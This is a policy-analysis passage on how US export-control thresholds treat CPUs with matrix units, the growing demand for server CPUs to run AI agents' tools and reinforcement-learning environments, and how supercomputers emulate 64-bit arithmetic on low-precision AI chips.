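Intel and AMD processors share an instruction set called x86, and in October 2024 the two companies set up a joint group to keep their chips compatible. AMD (2025) marked the group's first anniversary with an announcement of shared features. One of the agreed extensions is ACE (AI Compute Extensions), a new set of matrix instructions. HWCooling's *x86 ACE Instructions* reports that ACE appears to be incompatible with AMX, so programmers would have to write separate code for it. AMX exists only in Xeons, whereas AMD and Intel want ACE in everything from laptops to servers.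 AMD's Zen 7 cores, due around 2028, may be the first to have it. As of July 2026 no chip did, according to Chips and Cheese's *Is x86 ready to ACE it?*

ACE is designed to need little extra hardware. XPU.pub estimates in *Matrix Multiplication Comes to x86* (2026) that an AMX unit takes up 12 percent of a CPU's area, counting the nearest caches, while ACE should add only about 3 percent. An ACE instruction takes its inputs from the existing vector registers and performs 2,048 operations on 8-bit numbers. A designer can build a full grid of multipliers to perform them all in one cycle, or reuse the vector multipliers and spread the work over 16 cycles. The same software runs on both designs. XPU.pub expects only a modest speed-up from ACE, because a program has to move the results out of the matrix registers one row at a time.

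A rule that covered every CPU with matrix instructions would therefore not reliably separate fast chips from slow ones. One chip with ACE could be as fast as today's Xeons at AI arithmetic, and another could be barely faster than a chip with no matrix instructions.

### The floating-point unit as a precedent

In the early 1980s the processor in a PC could calculate directly only with whole numbers. Programs that needed fractions had to build each calculation from many smaller steps, which was slow. Intel's 8087, introduced in 1980, did this floating-point arithmetic in hardware. It was a separate chip with its own socket beside the CPU, and people bought it mainly for engineering, science and large spreadsheets.

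In 1989 Intel built the floating-point unit into the 486 processor, which it later called the 486DX. In 1991 it sold a cheaper version, the 486SX, with the floating-point unit disabled. Starting with the Pentium in 1993, all of Intel's main PC processors had a working floating-point unit, and the market for separate floating-point chips disappeared.

Matrix units are spreading in much the same way floating-point units did, and ACE could put them into most x86 processors. If that happens, a matrix unit will be no better a sign of a machine's purpose than a floating-point unit is now. If a government had restricted computers with a floating-point chip in 1985, the rule would have applied mostly to technical users at first, and to nearly every new PC ten years later.

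The floating-point coprocessor is a much weaker precedent for whether built-in matrix units will replace separate chips. The 486DX had a built-in floating-point unit, so its owners had no use for a coprocessor. But a neural network can keep many thousands of multipliers busy if the memory is fast enough, and a server CPU has limited room for multipliers and much slower memory than a data-centre GPU. Companies have kept buying huge numbers of GPUs since Xeons got matrix units.

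Floating-point units also became useful to many kinds of software, including games. So far, ordinary programs have little use for Intel's matrix unit, AMX, which only multiplies numbers of 16 bits or fewer. That is too imprecise for accounting and most simulations. Intel had planned to support one slightly longer format but removed it from its manual in June 2026.

### CSET's survey of 900 AI chips

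In August 2024 CSET published an analysis of whether US export rules covered CPUs. Export Compliance Daily reported on it on 27 August in *BIS Should Clarify Whether Chip Controls Apply to AI-Capable CPUs, Researchers Say* (2024). CSET compared over 900 AI chip products, including NPUs, circuit boards and licensed designs for processor cores, with the October 2023 thresholds.

Thirteen of Intel's Xeons appeared to need the notice procedure, a kind of expedited licence, before export to China. Four other products might need a full licence: three versions of Prodigy, a processor that the start-up Tachyum had announced but not yet released, and the D1, which Tesla designed for its own AI training computer. So the rule's strictest category did not yet include a server CPU that an ordinary company could buy. The 13 Xeons are better evidence of merging because they are standard products.

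CSET thinks the Bureau of Industry and Security probably didn't mean its AI controls to cover CPUs. The bureau's list of chips it had in mind for those controls includes GPUs and several kinds of accelerator but not CPUs, while a milder anti-terrorism control updated at the same time mentions CPUs. CSET notes that the bureau may also not have expected CPUs to become so fast for some years. Either way, the wording covers any chip that exceeds the thresholds.

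### The TPP of one Xeon

The Xeon Platinum 8592+, which Intel launched in December 2023, has 64 cores and runs at 2.9 gigahertz when all of them are boosted. By CSET's method, its speed on 8-bit numbers is:

**64 cores × 2,048 operations per cycle × 2.9 billion cycles per second = about 380 TOPS**

Its TPP is therefore 380 × 8 = 3,040, or 19 percent of an H100's. The processor's two pieces of silicon have a combined area of roughly 1,500 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 2. A data-centre chip with these figures needs advance notice, which fits CSET's finding.

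The result depends on the clock speed. At the base speed of 1.9 gigahertz, the TPP would be about 1,990 and the density 1.3, and the chip would need no notice. CSET used the all-core boost speed where Intel gave one. The rule partly supports this choice because it specifies the highest theoretically possible rate, but CSET still wanted the bureau to set a standard for CPUs.

Newer Xeons are well above the limit. The 128-core Xeon 6980P came out in September 2024, a month after CSET's analysis, and has an all-core boost speed of 3.2 gigahertz. The same calculation gives 839 TOPS and a TPP of about 6,710, almost exactly that of the RTX 5090 gaming card. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a full licence whatever its density.

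AMD's server CPUs have no matrix units, and their TPP is lower even with more cores. The EPYC 9965 has 192 cores, each able to do 256 operations per cycle on 8-bit numbers. Even if every core ran at the chip's top speed of 3.7 gigahertz, its TPP would be about 1,455.

### Why real speeds are lower

CSET's calculation assumes that cooling is sufficient, that all the data is already inside the core, and that no operation has to wait for the result of another. Real programs seldom meet all these conditions.

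OmoriYu (2025), in *Intel AMX (Advanced Matrix Extension) Explained (Introduction)*, compared AMX with AVX-512 on matrix multiplication. In theory AMX was 16 times as fast per core, but the measured speedup was 11.7 times on one core and only twofold on 112 cores. OmoriYu suspects that clock speed and software optimisation are among the causes of the shortfall. Heavy arithmetic makes a chip hotter, so a processor usually has to slow its clock when all its matrix units are in use.

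Memory bandwidth also limits performance. The 64-core Xeon can read about 358 gigabytes per second, so it needs more than 1,000 operations per byte to keep its matrix units busy, compared with about 590 for an H100. TPP therefore overstates the usable performance of both chips, and the Xeon's by more. When the Xeon generates text for one user from 8-bit weights, it performs two operations per byte, or about 0.7 trillion per second, which is 0.2 percent of its peak.

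The export rules use theoretical peak speeds because an official can calculate them from a datasheet, whereas measured speeds depend on the program and how well it has been tuned. But a CPU's peak speed is a less reliable indicator of how much AI work it will do than a GPU's is.

### Exempting CPUs or controlling them

CSET describes a choice between exempting CPUs from the AI chip rules and continuing to cover them.

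An exemption would give China more chips for running AI models. Companies were already using CPUs for this in 2024. The Chinese provider Alibaba Cloud advertised Xeons as an alternative to AI chips, and Naver, a South Korean company, was replacing Nvidia GPUs with Xeons for some applications. As far as CSET knew, developers used CPUs mainly to run models, not to train them. But moving a model to a CPU could free an AI chip for training.

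How much this would help China depends on the model. Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD's new ACE CPU extensions* says CPUs can suit small models, as well as single-user tasks that need a quick response. For a large model with many users, matching just one H100's TPP would take five of the 64-core Xeons, which together would have only about half the H100's memory bandwidth.

Export controls on CPUs would reduce American companies' sales. Intel earned 27 percent of its 2023 revenue in China, though that figure covers all its products, not just server chips. CSET expects that Chinese customers would worry about losing access to more American processors and would turn to domestic designers such as Loongson, T-Head and HiSilicon. The extra revenue could speed up the development of Chinese CPUs, and the United States would lose some of its leverage.

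CSET also expects American makers to avoid much of the problem by selling Chinese customers processors with the matrix or vector instructions disabled, which would preserve a good part of their revenue. The lasting damage would then come mostly from customers' fear of further restrictions, which is hard to estimate.

Controls on CPUs are also harder to enforce. Chip factories had to look more closely at any design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use. Very few CPUs have such memory, so most would escape this check. CPU designers rely heavily on licensed instruction sets and core designs from companies such as Arm. If the bureau keeps its controls on CPUs, CSET recommends that it restrict those licences as well, since a Chinese company could otherwise use them to design its own fast CPU.

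### The rules since 2024

The later rules depend on the same entries in the US control list, so a CPU's TPP and density still matter. Under the January 2026 policy, a company applying to export the 128-core Xeon to China could ask for case-by-case review, because the chip is far below the policy's limits on TPP and memory bandwidth.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued on 19 November, covers data centres abroad. Exporters need a licence if they know that controlled chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with a combined TPP of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s or 1,800 of the 128-core Xeons. A large cloud provider may have that many CPUs in one place for ordinary business,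 so on paper it could exceed the limit with CPUs alone.

The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, from this licence requirement. Because the exemption depends on how a chip is used, the exporter or the data centre has to know what the customer is running.

Under the same rule, designers in countries subject to the licence requirement also have fewer ways to overcome the January 2025 presumption that their advanced chips are AI chips. The presumption covers advanced logic chips as a group, so a new CPU from one of these designers can start out in the same legal position as a GPU.

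None of this amounts to a ban on server CPUs. In June 2026, Nvidia was telling Chinese clients they could order its new Vera CPU, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia rolls out Vera CPUs for Chinese market* (2026).

### Selling CPUs with the matrix unit turned off

Disabling AMX reduces a Xeon's speed on 8-bit numbers from 2,048 operations per core per cycle to 256. At the same clock speeds, TPP falls to an eighth:

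| Server CPU | TPP with matrix units | TPP without |
|---|---|---|
| Xeon Platinum 8592+, 64 cores | 3,040 | 380 |
| Xeon 6980P, 128 cores | 6,710 | 840 |
| EPYC 9965, 192 cores | Has none | 1,455 |

Both Xeons would then be far below every threshold in the rule, and customers who run databases or websites would notice no difference. Intel already sells Xeons with many small cores and no AMX for such work. This is a cleaner separation than Nvidia achieved with its gaming cards, whose Chinese versions lost only part of their AI speed.

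Intel has disabled instructions in finished chips before. Its Alder Lake PC processors of 2021 contained circuits for AVX-512 instructions. Intel first turned these circuits off through microcode, the low-level software inside a processor, and later physically fused them off. Some owners of early Alder Lake chips got AVX-512 back by using older microcode. Fusing is much safer for an export rule because owners can't reverse it.

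An operating system has to enable AMX before any program can use it, so a cloud company could also leave it off for some customers without buying different chips. That could help a regulator who trusts the cloud company, but it would not stop a buyer who controls the operating system from enabling AMX.

A Xeon without AMX can still run a language model. With an 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, memory limits the 64-core chip to about 45 tokens per second for one user, with or without AMX. Without AMX, reading a 10,000-token prompt would take at least 3.4 seconds instead of 0.4, and the chip could serve far fewer users at once. Disabling AMX would therefore hinder a company that wants to offer AI to the public from CPUs, but not an employee who runs a small model on the office server.

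The method works because AMX is a separate circuit that most programs never use. In an ACE processor that reuses the vector multipliers, turning off the matrix instructions would reduce speed only a little, because the vector instructions could still use those multipliers. To cut the TPP further, a maker would have to disable vector instructions too or sell chips with fewer cores, and either would slow video encoding and scientific software as well as AI.

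## AI agents and the demand for ordinary server processors

A server CPU can do a lot of work for AI even with its matrix unit turned off. In an AI agent, a model writes commands and another processor, normally an ordinary CPU, carries them out. In 2026, AI companies wanted so many of these CPUs that Intel could not meet demand.

### How a model and a CPU take turns

NVIDIA gives a small programming task as an example. A model has a short program in a file called hello.c and needs to find out whether it works:

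1. The model, running on a GPU, generates the text of a command: `gcc -o hello hello.c ; ./hello`. The first half tells a compiler to translate the program into instructions for the processor, and the second half starts it.
2. The agent's software passes the command to a CPU, which runs the compiler and then the program.
3. The CPU returns the program's output, "Hello, world!", along with the code 0, which means that there was no error.
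4. The software adds this result to the model's prompt, and the model generates the next step.

A GPU would be very bad at running a compiler, because a compiler makes a long series of small decisions, most of which depend on earlier ones, and needs an operating system with files. The same is true of a web browser or a database. The CPU usually runs each agent's commands in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with its own files, so that a bad command can't damage anything outside it.

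An agent repeats this loop many times in a real task. A coding agent may read some files, change one, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. According to AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* (2026), an agent in a company also queries databases, checks permissions and operates other business software, all of which is work for CPUs.

Developers use the same loop to train models by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The developer gives the model a task whose result a computer can check, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests. The model makes many attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. Each attempt needs its own sandbox, or "environment". With 1,000 tasks and 16 attempts at each, the developer needs 16,000 environments, preferably all at once, so that the GPUs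 don't sit idle for long before the results arrive.

CPUs therefore contribute to training as well as inference. The usual measure of a training run includes almost none of this work, because it counts six operations per weight per token, which covers only the arithmetic inside the network. A licence requirement for training runs above a certain number of FLOP would leave out nearly all the work done in the environments.

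### Five agents on two machines

How much of an agent's time goes to this work depends heavily on the task. Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, a study from Georgia Tech and Intel that they revised in 2026, timed five kinds of agent on two machines. One had a 64-core Intel Xeon and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000, a workstation graphics card. The other had Nvidia's 72-core Grace CPU and an H200, a faster data-centre GPU. The table gives the share of total time that went to the agent's main tool and not to the model:

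| Agent and task | Main tool | Slower GPU | Faster GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haystack, questions about documents | Search through 115 GB of text | 81–83% | Up to 89% |
| ChemCrow, large molecules | Calculation of molecules' shapes | 85% | 88% |
| LangChain, questions about web pages | Summarising program | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, coding | Commands and Python programs | 25–38% | Up to 65% |
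| Toolformer, arithmetic problems | Online calculator | About 12% | About 23% |

The coding agent is probably the most important case, because coding is among the main uses of agents. Suppose a task takes 100 seconds on the first machine, 38 for the tools and 62 for the model. If the tools also take 38 seconds on the second machine but make up 65 percent of the total, the whole task takes 58 seconds and the model takes 20, so the model is running about three times as fast. Raj and colleagues found that the H200 was 2.8 times as fast as the other GPU when running 128 coding tasks at once, so the faster GPU probably explains most of the change. The machines also had different CPUs, which may have contributed.

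When tools running on the CPU take 65 percent of a task's time, even an infinitely fast GPU would shorten the task by only 35 percent. A CPU twice as fast would shorten it by almost a third. As GPUs get faster, the tools take a larger share of the time, which gives GPU owners more reason to spend money on CPUs.

Running many agents together makes the problem worse. When the researchers increased the number of simultaneous coding tasks from 64 to 128, the average command took 53 percent longer on the Xeon and 94 percent longer on the Grace CPU, because there were more tasks than cores. The model's part, which ran on the H200, took only 6 percent longer. GPUs handle extra requests well because they process them in batches, but an ordinary program mostly needs a core to itself.

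The highest figures may overstate the CPU's importance. Two of the five researchers work for Intel, which sells CPUs. The document agent compares each question with every item in its collection, whereas many real systems use a faster approximate search. The web agent summarises pages with a simple program on the CPU, but a developer could use a language model instead. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and a larger model on the same GPU would take longer per step, reducing the CPU's share of the total time.

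Time also doesn't measure computation or cost. Raj's team measured how much energy each chip in the second machine used above its idle level. The CPU accounted for 61 percent of that energy in the document search, but only 10 to 16 percent when the machine ran a few coding tasks and 33 percent when it ran 128.

Vendors tend to quote high figures for the CPU's share of an agent's running time. AMD's sales document *Why Is Everyone Talking About CPUs and Agentic AI?* puts it at 50 to 90 percent. Toolformer on both machines and the coding agent on the first fall well outside that range.

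Better software may also reduce demand for CPUs. Raj and colleagues capped the number of CPU-heavy tasks that could run at once, so the tasks competed less for cores. Under heavy load, this let the second machine complete 1.7 times as many web-research requests with the same chips.

### What makes a CPU good for agents

*CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brown University, tested which CPU features affect the speed of AI agents' tasks. The researchers recorded a model's answers on 39 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of work done with typed commands. They then replayed the recordings on an Intel desktop processor, changing one setting at a time, and subtracted the simulated time for the model. Every run used the same commands, so differences between runs came from the CPU.

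For a single agent, raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz made the CPU's part of a typical task about 1.15 times as fast. Nothing else made much difference. Going from one core to four gave a speedup of at most 5 percent, and going from four to eight had almost no effect. Doubling the speed of the main memory changed the typical time by about 1 percent. With eight agents on eight cores, the higher clock speed helped more, making tasks 1.34 times as fast, and speeding up the parts of the chip that the cores share also made tasks up to 15 percent faster.

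A language model mainly needs memory bandwidth and parallel arithmetic, but an agent's tools need a core that runs ordinary instructions quickly. The processor in the test can run at up to 5.9 gigahertz, while related server chips reach about 4. A core in a good gaming PC may therefore be better for a single agent than one in a data centre.

The results come from one desktop chip and one kind of task, and other tasks can behave differently. Adiletta and colleagues cite an experiment in which a question-answering agent responded 13 times as fast with eight cores as with two. Their own memory test used only one agent, so it doesn't show how much bandwidth a server running dozens of agents needs.

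### Nvidia's Vera

Nvidia, which makes most of its money from GPUs, now sells Vera, a CPU designed for agents. Vera has 88 cores of Nvidia's own design and reads up to 1,200 gigabytes per second from memory, more than three times as much as the 64-core Xeon of 2023. Vera can also calculate with 8-bit floating-point numbers. For reinforcement learning, Nvidia offers a rack of 256 of these CPUs that it says can run over 22,500 environments at once, or one per core (256 × 88 = 22,528).

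Most of Vera's features would speed up any program:

| Feature of Vera | What it does | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Branch predictor | Guesses the outcome of a decision so that the core can carry on | Nearly all software |
| Wide cores | Decode up to ten instructions per cycle | Nearly all software |
| Links between cores | Move data quickly from one core to another | Databases, simulations, agents |
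| Memory bandwidth | Supplies all cores with data at once | Data analysis, simulations, running models |
| 8-bit floating-point numbers | Shorten the numbers in a neural network | Almost only AI |

A compiler, for example, benefits from branch prediction because it is full of instructions such as "if this character is a bracket, do that". Waiting for each answer would waste many cycles, so the core guesses, and throws the work away if the guess was wrong. Matrix multiplication contains hardly any such decisions, and a chip that did nothing else would barely need a predictor. Nvidia calls Vera's predictor "neural", but AMD advertised a neural predictor in its PC processors in 2017, so the label doesn't mean that a chip is an AI chip.

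Memory bandwidth is the hardest feature to classify as general-purpose or AI, because it helps ordinary data analysis but also makes Vera fairly good at running small models by itself. With an 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, memory bandwidth limits Vera to 150 tokens per second for one user (1,200 GB/s ÷ 8 GB), compared with 45 on the older Xeon. The 8-bit format is the only feature that serves AI almost exclusively, and Vera would run agents' tools just as fast without it.

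Nvidia says Vera runs agents' sandboxes more than 1.8 times as fast under full load as a competing chip, which it identifies only as the latest x86 CPU. It also says each Vera core executes up to 50 percent more instructions per cycle than a core in Grace, Vera's predecessor. The Brown study gives little support to Nvidia's emphasis on bandwidth, though Nvidia is referring to a chip with all 88 cores busy.

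### One CPU for every GPU?

CPU makers expect AI data centres to need many more CPUs for each GPU. Dave Zinsner, Intel's finance chief, told investors in April 2026 that training typically uses seven or eight GPUs per CPU and inference three or four (Fortune, 2026). For agents, he expected about one to one, or slightly more CPUs than GPUs, according to Wccftech's *Intel Just Had One Of Their Biggest Earnings Calls Ever*. AMD also sees a move from one CPU for every four to eight GPUs towards equal numbers. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs would need about 13,000 CPUs at the training ratio and 100,000 at one to one.

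AMD expects companies to install separate racks of CPU servers for agents next to their GPU racks, and advises against simply putting more CPUs into the GPU servers. Some operators already have far more than one CPU per GPU. Adiletta and colleagues mention SwarmX, a scheduling system that its developers tested on infrastructure with 1,000 GPUs and nearly a million CPU cores. At 88 cores per CPU, that would be about 11 CPUs for every GPU.

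But many companies don't build this way yet. Martin (2026), in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*, spoke to an executive at an American firm that installs Intel systems for businesses. He said his customers were not yet building data centres for agents that need equal numbers, though he expected their demand for CPUs to grow.

AMD has raised its forecast for the server CPU market twice in eight months:

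| Date of AMD's forecast | Growth per year | Market in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 18% | $60 billion |
| May 2026 | Over 35% | Over $120 billion |
| July 2026 | Over 50% | About $220 billion |

The first figure comes from MarketBeat and the second from AMD's statement. *AMD says server CPU market to hit US$220B by 2030* (Wang, 2026) reports the latest increase, and GamesBeat's *AMD CEO says data center revenue more than doubled year-over-year* gives the growth rate. AMD CEO Lisa Su put the current market at about $25 billion, according to Outlook Business. All three forecasts are consistent with a market of roughly that size in 2025, so AMD has changed its forecast without changing its estimate of the current market.

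AMD's forecast more than tripled in eight months, which makes it a poor guide to 2030, especially since AMD sells these chips. It is also in dollars, so higher prices would help it come true. Still, AMD expects CPUs for agents to make up more than half of the $220 billion, according to 李's *1200亿→2200亿美元！AMD重估AI时代CPU*, an article about a Barclays research note. That would be over $110 billion, more than four times what the world now spends on server CPUs. Even if AMD is wrong by a factor of two, agents could become the largest use of a kind of chip that companies used to buy for websites and databases.

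### Intel's shortage

Sales are better evidence of demand than forecasts, and Intel was already attributing lost sales to limited supply in its *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* from January 2026. In Intel's April comments (2026), chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said demand exceeded supply in all of the company's businesses, especially server CPUs. By July, demand for server CPUs far outpaced supply, and Intel raised its planned investment for the year to more than $20 billion, according to its second-quarter comments (2026).

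Revenue in Intel's data-centre business grew faster each quarter. It rose 22 percent from a year earlier to $5.1 billion in the first quarter, and 59 percent to $6.3 billion in the second. In the third it rose 78 percent to $7.3 billion, the strongest growth in 15 years, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). Some of the growth came from higher prices and some from chips that Intel designs for particular customers, so the number of CPUs it sold probably grew more slowly than revenue.

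High demand only partly explains the shortage. Martin reports that Tan named three supply problems in October. One of Intel's manufacturing processes was too slow and produced too few usable chips, the whole industry was short of a material for packaging chips, and an explosion that killed two workers had shut down a factory in Israel. A company with fewer such problems might have met more of the demand.

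The shortage doesn't affect all buyers equally. The executive in Martin's article had not seen the shortage himself. He suspected that server makers such as Dell had secured enough CPUs for ordinary business customers, while the largest cloud companies would buy everything Intel had.

### Inspecting a CPU that works for agents

General-purpose devices such as phones, PCs and gaming cards now contain AI circuits. AI agents, by contrast, have started to use general-purpose chips for general-purpose work. The same chips then serve both AI and other computing, so a regulator can infer even less about their use from the hardware than with a gaming card.

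An inspector who finds an AMD EPYC 9965 in a server cannot tell from the chip whether the server is used for AI. The processor's many cores suit it to running agents, but the same model may also run an airline's booking system. It has no matrix units and is below every threshold in the US export rules. Disabling matrix instructions on processors that have them would not prevent their use for agents, because tools that agents run, such as compilers, do not need those instructions.

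Marketing is no better as a test, because a maker could change how it advertises a chip without changing the chip itself. Nvidia advertises Vera as a CPU for agents, and AMD speaks of "agentic" CPUs.

Even checking which program a CPU is running would often fail to reveal an AI agent, because agents' sandboxes run the same compilers, browsers and Python programs that human programmers use. An inspector might notice thousands of short-lived sandboxes exchanging text with a model, but only that exchange would point to agents, since large software companies also start thousands of sandboxes to test their own code automatically.

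The CPUs can be in a different building or country from the GPUs that run that model, because the text they exchange is short enough to send easily over the internet. The command in Nvidia's example is 30 characters long, and the reply is about as short. A company could rent the CPUs by the hour from a cloud provider that has no AI chips.

### Limiting the accelerators instead

A regulator may not need to identify these CPUs, because an agent needs a model to work and the best models run on accelerators. Companies that profit from the demand for CPUs acknowledge the importance of accelerators. In Intel's April comments, Tan calls them "central to frontier AI". AMD calls GPUs critical for running models, and Nvidia calls them essential for both inference and training. AMD also expects companies to spend about $1.4 trillion on AI accelerators in 2030, over six times as much as on server CPUs.

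So a rule could cover accelerators and exempt CPUs. A threshold of half an H100's TPP would exempt the EPYC, and even the 128-core Xeon with its matrix units on. The rule would still cover reinforcement learning of large models, because the CPUs only produce the results of each attempt, and updating the weights takes accelerators.

Small models are an exception. The model in the Brown study has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, which take up 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Vera's memory is fast enough to generate up to 800 tokens per second for a single user. A company could therefore run the model and its tools on the same CPUs, without an accelerator. Such agents are far less capable than the best ones, but a rule limited to accelerators would not cover them.

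Better CPUs can also get more work out of the accelerators that a rule allows. In the coding test, the tools took up to 65 percent of the time. If the GPU were idle during that time, infinitely fast CPUs would let it complete up to about 2.9 times as many tasks (1 ÷ 0.35). Operators usually fill such gaps with other agents' requests, so the real gain would be smaller. A regulator could account for the gain by setting a somewhat lower limit on accelerators.

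A limit on AI accelerators would hurt CPU makers even if it exempted CPUs. At a ratio of one CPU per GPU, a data centre would need one fewer CPU for each accelerator it was not allowed to install. While CPUs are scarce, other server buyers would benefit from the lower demand. But Intel is investing heavily to meet demand from AI, so even a company that mainly sells general-purpose processors would have a reason to oppose the limit.

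## Scientific supercomputers built from AI chips

Weather forecasting, physics and engineering needed very fast computers long before language models existed, and a government that limits AI would presumably want to leave that work alone. But many of the computers that now do this work contain the kind of accelerators that AI companies buy. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a huge set of equations with 64-bit numbers. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), 276 of the 500 used accelerators in June 2026, up from 255 six months earlier. Machines with accelerators supplied 86.2 percent of the list's total speed in November 2025, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025).

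The fastest machine, LineShine in Shenzhen, is an exception because it uses only CPUs (TOP500, 2026). It kept first place in November with 2.198 exaflops, about 2.2 billion billion operations per second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The next four machines in the ranking, three American and one German, all use GPUs.

### Why simulations use long numbers

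A weather simulation divides the air into cells, calculates how each cell changes over a short time step, and repeats this many times. The change in one step can be tiny compared with the value itself. Suppose the air in a cell is at 288 kelvin (about 15 °C) and warms by 0.01 degrees per step. Near 288, the usual 16-bit format can only represent every quarter of a degree, so the computer rounds 288.01 back to 288. After 1,000 steps the air should be ten degrees warmer, but the simulated air hasn't warmed at all. In the 32-bit format, the values near 288 are only about 0.00003 degrees apart, and in the 64-bit format they are far closer still.

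Some simulations don't need 64-bit numbers. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs its daily forecasts with 32-bit numbers, according to Nvidia's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS*. But when Nvidia tested part of the forecasting software with a format that keeps only about as many digits as a 16-bit number, the errors in wind and temperature were large.

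### 64-bit speed from the A100 to Rubin

Nvidia's data-centre chips have circuits for both long and short numbers, but the company has put most of its effort into the short ones. The table gives speeds in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity:

| Chip | Year | 64-bit, native | Fastest floating-point format | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 19.5 | 312 (16-bit) | 16 |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 30 |
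| B200 | 2024 | 40 | 9,000 (4-bit) | 225 |
| B300 | 2025 | About 1 | 15,000 (4-bit) | Over 10,000 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 33 | 35,000 (4-bit) | About 1,060 |

The first three 64-bit speeds come from The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision*. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) lists a 4-bit speed of 18,000 for the B200. The table shows half that because the listed speed probably assumes sparsity. The Rubin speeds come from TechBriefly (2026) and Dataconomy.

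Part of the rise in the ratio comes from ever shorter number formats, but the ratio of 16-bit to 64-bit speed still rose from about 15 on the H100 to about 56 on the B200. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while 64-bit speed took between 2.05 and 3.79 years to double. At those rates, 16-bit speed grows nearly 130-fold in a decade and 64-bit speed grows between 6- and 29-fold.

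The B300, the graphics processor in the GB300, has almost no 64-bit floating-point hardware. The Next Platform's *TACC’s “Horizon” Supercomputer Sets The Pace For Academic Science* calls the chip a very bad choice for a simulation centre. Nvidia restored much of the native 64-bit speed in Rubin, but only to half that of the H100's matrix units.

AMD has instead increased the 64-bit speed of its chips. Its MI250X of 2021 reached 95.7 trillion 64-bit operations per second, and its MI300X of 2023 reached 163.4 trillion. AMD (2026) projects more than 200 trillion for the MI430X, over six times Rubin's native 64-bit speed.

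A rule that exempted chips with fast 64-bit arithmetic as scientific would let through the MI430X, for which AMD also promises leading AI speeds, according to Wccftech's *AMD MI430X Is The “Highest Performance” FP64 GPU Ever Built*. TPP has the opposite fault, because it can give a high score to a scientific chip with no low-precision circuits. The MI430X's 64-bit circuits alone would give it a TPP of 200 × 64 = 12,800, or 81 percent of an H100's.

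### Building a 64-bit product from 8-bit ones

Nvidia's main offer to scientists who miss the 64-bit circuits is to imitate them with the low-precision matrix units. The method is called the Ozaki scheme. Suppose a chip can multiply only two-digit whole numbers, and somebody needs 12.34 × 20.15 + 0.56 × 31.02:

1. The software aligns the numbers by writing them all in hundredths: 1234, 2015, 0056 and 3102.
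2. It splits each into an upper and a lower slice: 12 and 34, 20 and 15, 00 and 56, 31 and 02.
3. The chip multiplies the slices in every combination and adds up the products. Upper times upper gives 12×20 + 0×31 = 240. Upper times lower gives 12×15 + 0×2 = 180, lower times upper gives 34×20 + 56×31 = 2,416, and lower times lower gives 34×15 + 56×2 = 622.
4. The software shifts each total to its proper place and adds them: 2,400,000 + 18,000 + 241,600 + 622 = 2,660,222.
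5. It puts the decimal point back, which gives 266.0222. This is exactly right.

A 64-bit number has 53 significant bits. Nvidia's formula, quoted in the forum thread *Nvidia and fp64?*, adds one to that count, divides by eight and rounds up, which gives seven 8-bit slices. The matrix units keep their running totals as 32-bit whole numbers, so the third step involves no rounding.

Seven slices on each side make 49 combinations, but software can skip those that affect only digits beyond the required precision, leaving 28. The B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it could reach at most about 160 trillion emulated 64-bit operations per second (4,500 ÷ 28), four times its native 64-bit speed. Wccftech's table lists 150 trillion.

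The alignment step is a weakness when numbers differ greatly in size. If the same row contained both 12,000,000 and 0.56, the slices would have to cover ten digits instead of four. Nvidia's software therefore inspects the numbers first, chooses how many bits to keep, and uses the native 64-bit circuits when emulation would offer no advantage.

*Ozaki 2.5* (2026) describes a newer version of the scheme that works with remainders. To multiply 13 by 17, for example, it divides each number by 7, 8 and 9. The remainders are 6, 5 and 4 for 13, and 3, 1 and 8 for 17. Multiplying each pair and taking remainders again gives 4, 5 and 5, and the only whole number below 504 that leaves those remainders is 221, the answer. In its basic form, this version needs one small multiplication per divisor, instead of one for each pair of slices. Preparing the inputs also takes time, which can limit the overall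 speed on recent chips. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (Mukunoki, 2025) adapts the scheme to 8-bit floating-point units, which Nvidia's newest chips favour over units for 8-bit whole numbers.

### How well emulation works

Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation* reports gains of up to 13.2-fold for matrix multiplication alone on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Whole programs gain less. In Nvidia's test of Quantum Espresso, a widely used materials program, it ran 1.5 times as fast when the software chose the precision. With only 39 significant bits, or five slices, it ran nearly three times as fast and the results still agreed to 12 digits. Nvidia used the server edition of its RTX PRO 6000, a card with very little 64-bit hardware, which makes emulation look better than it would on a chip with more.

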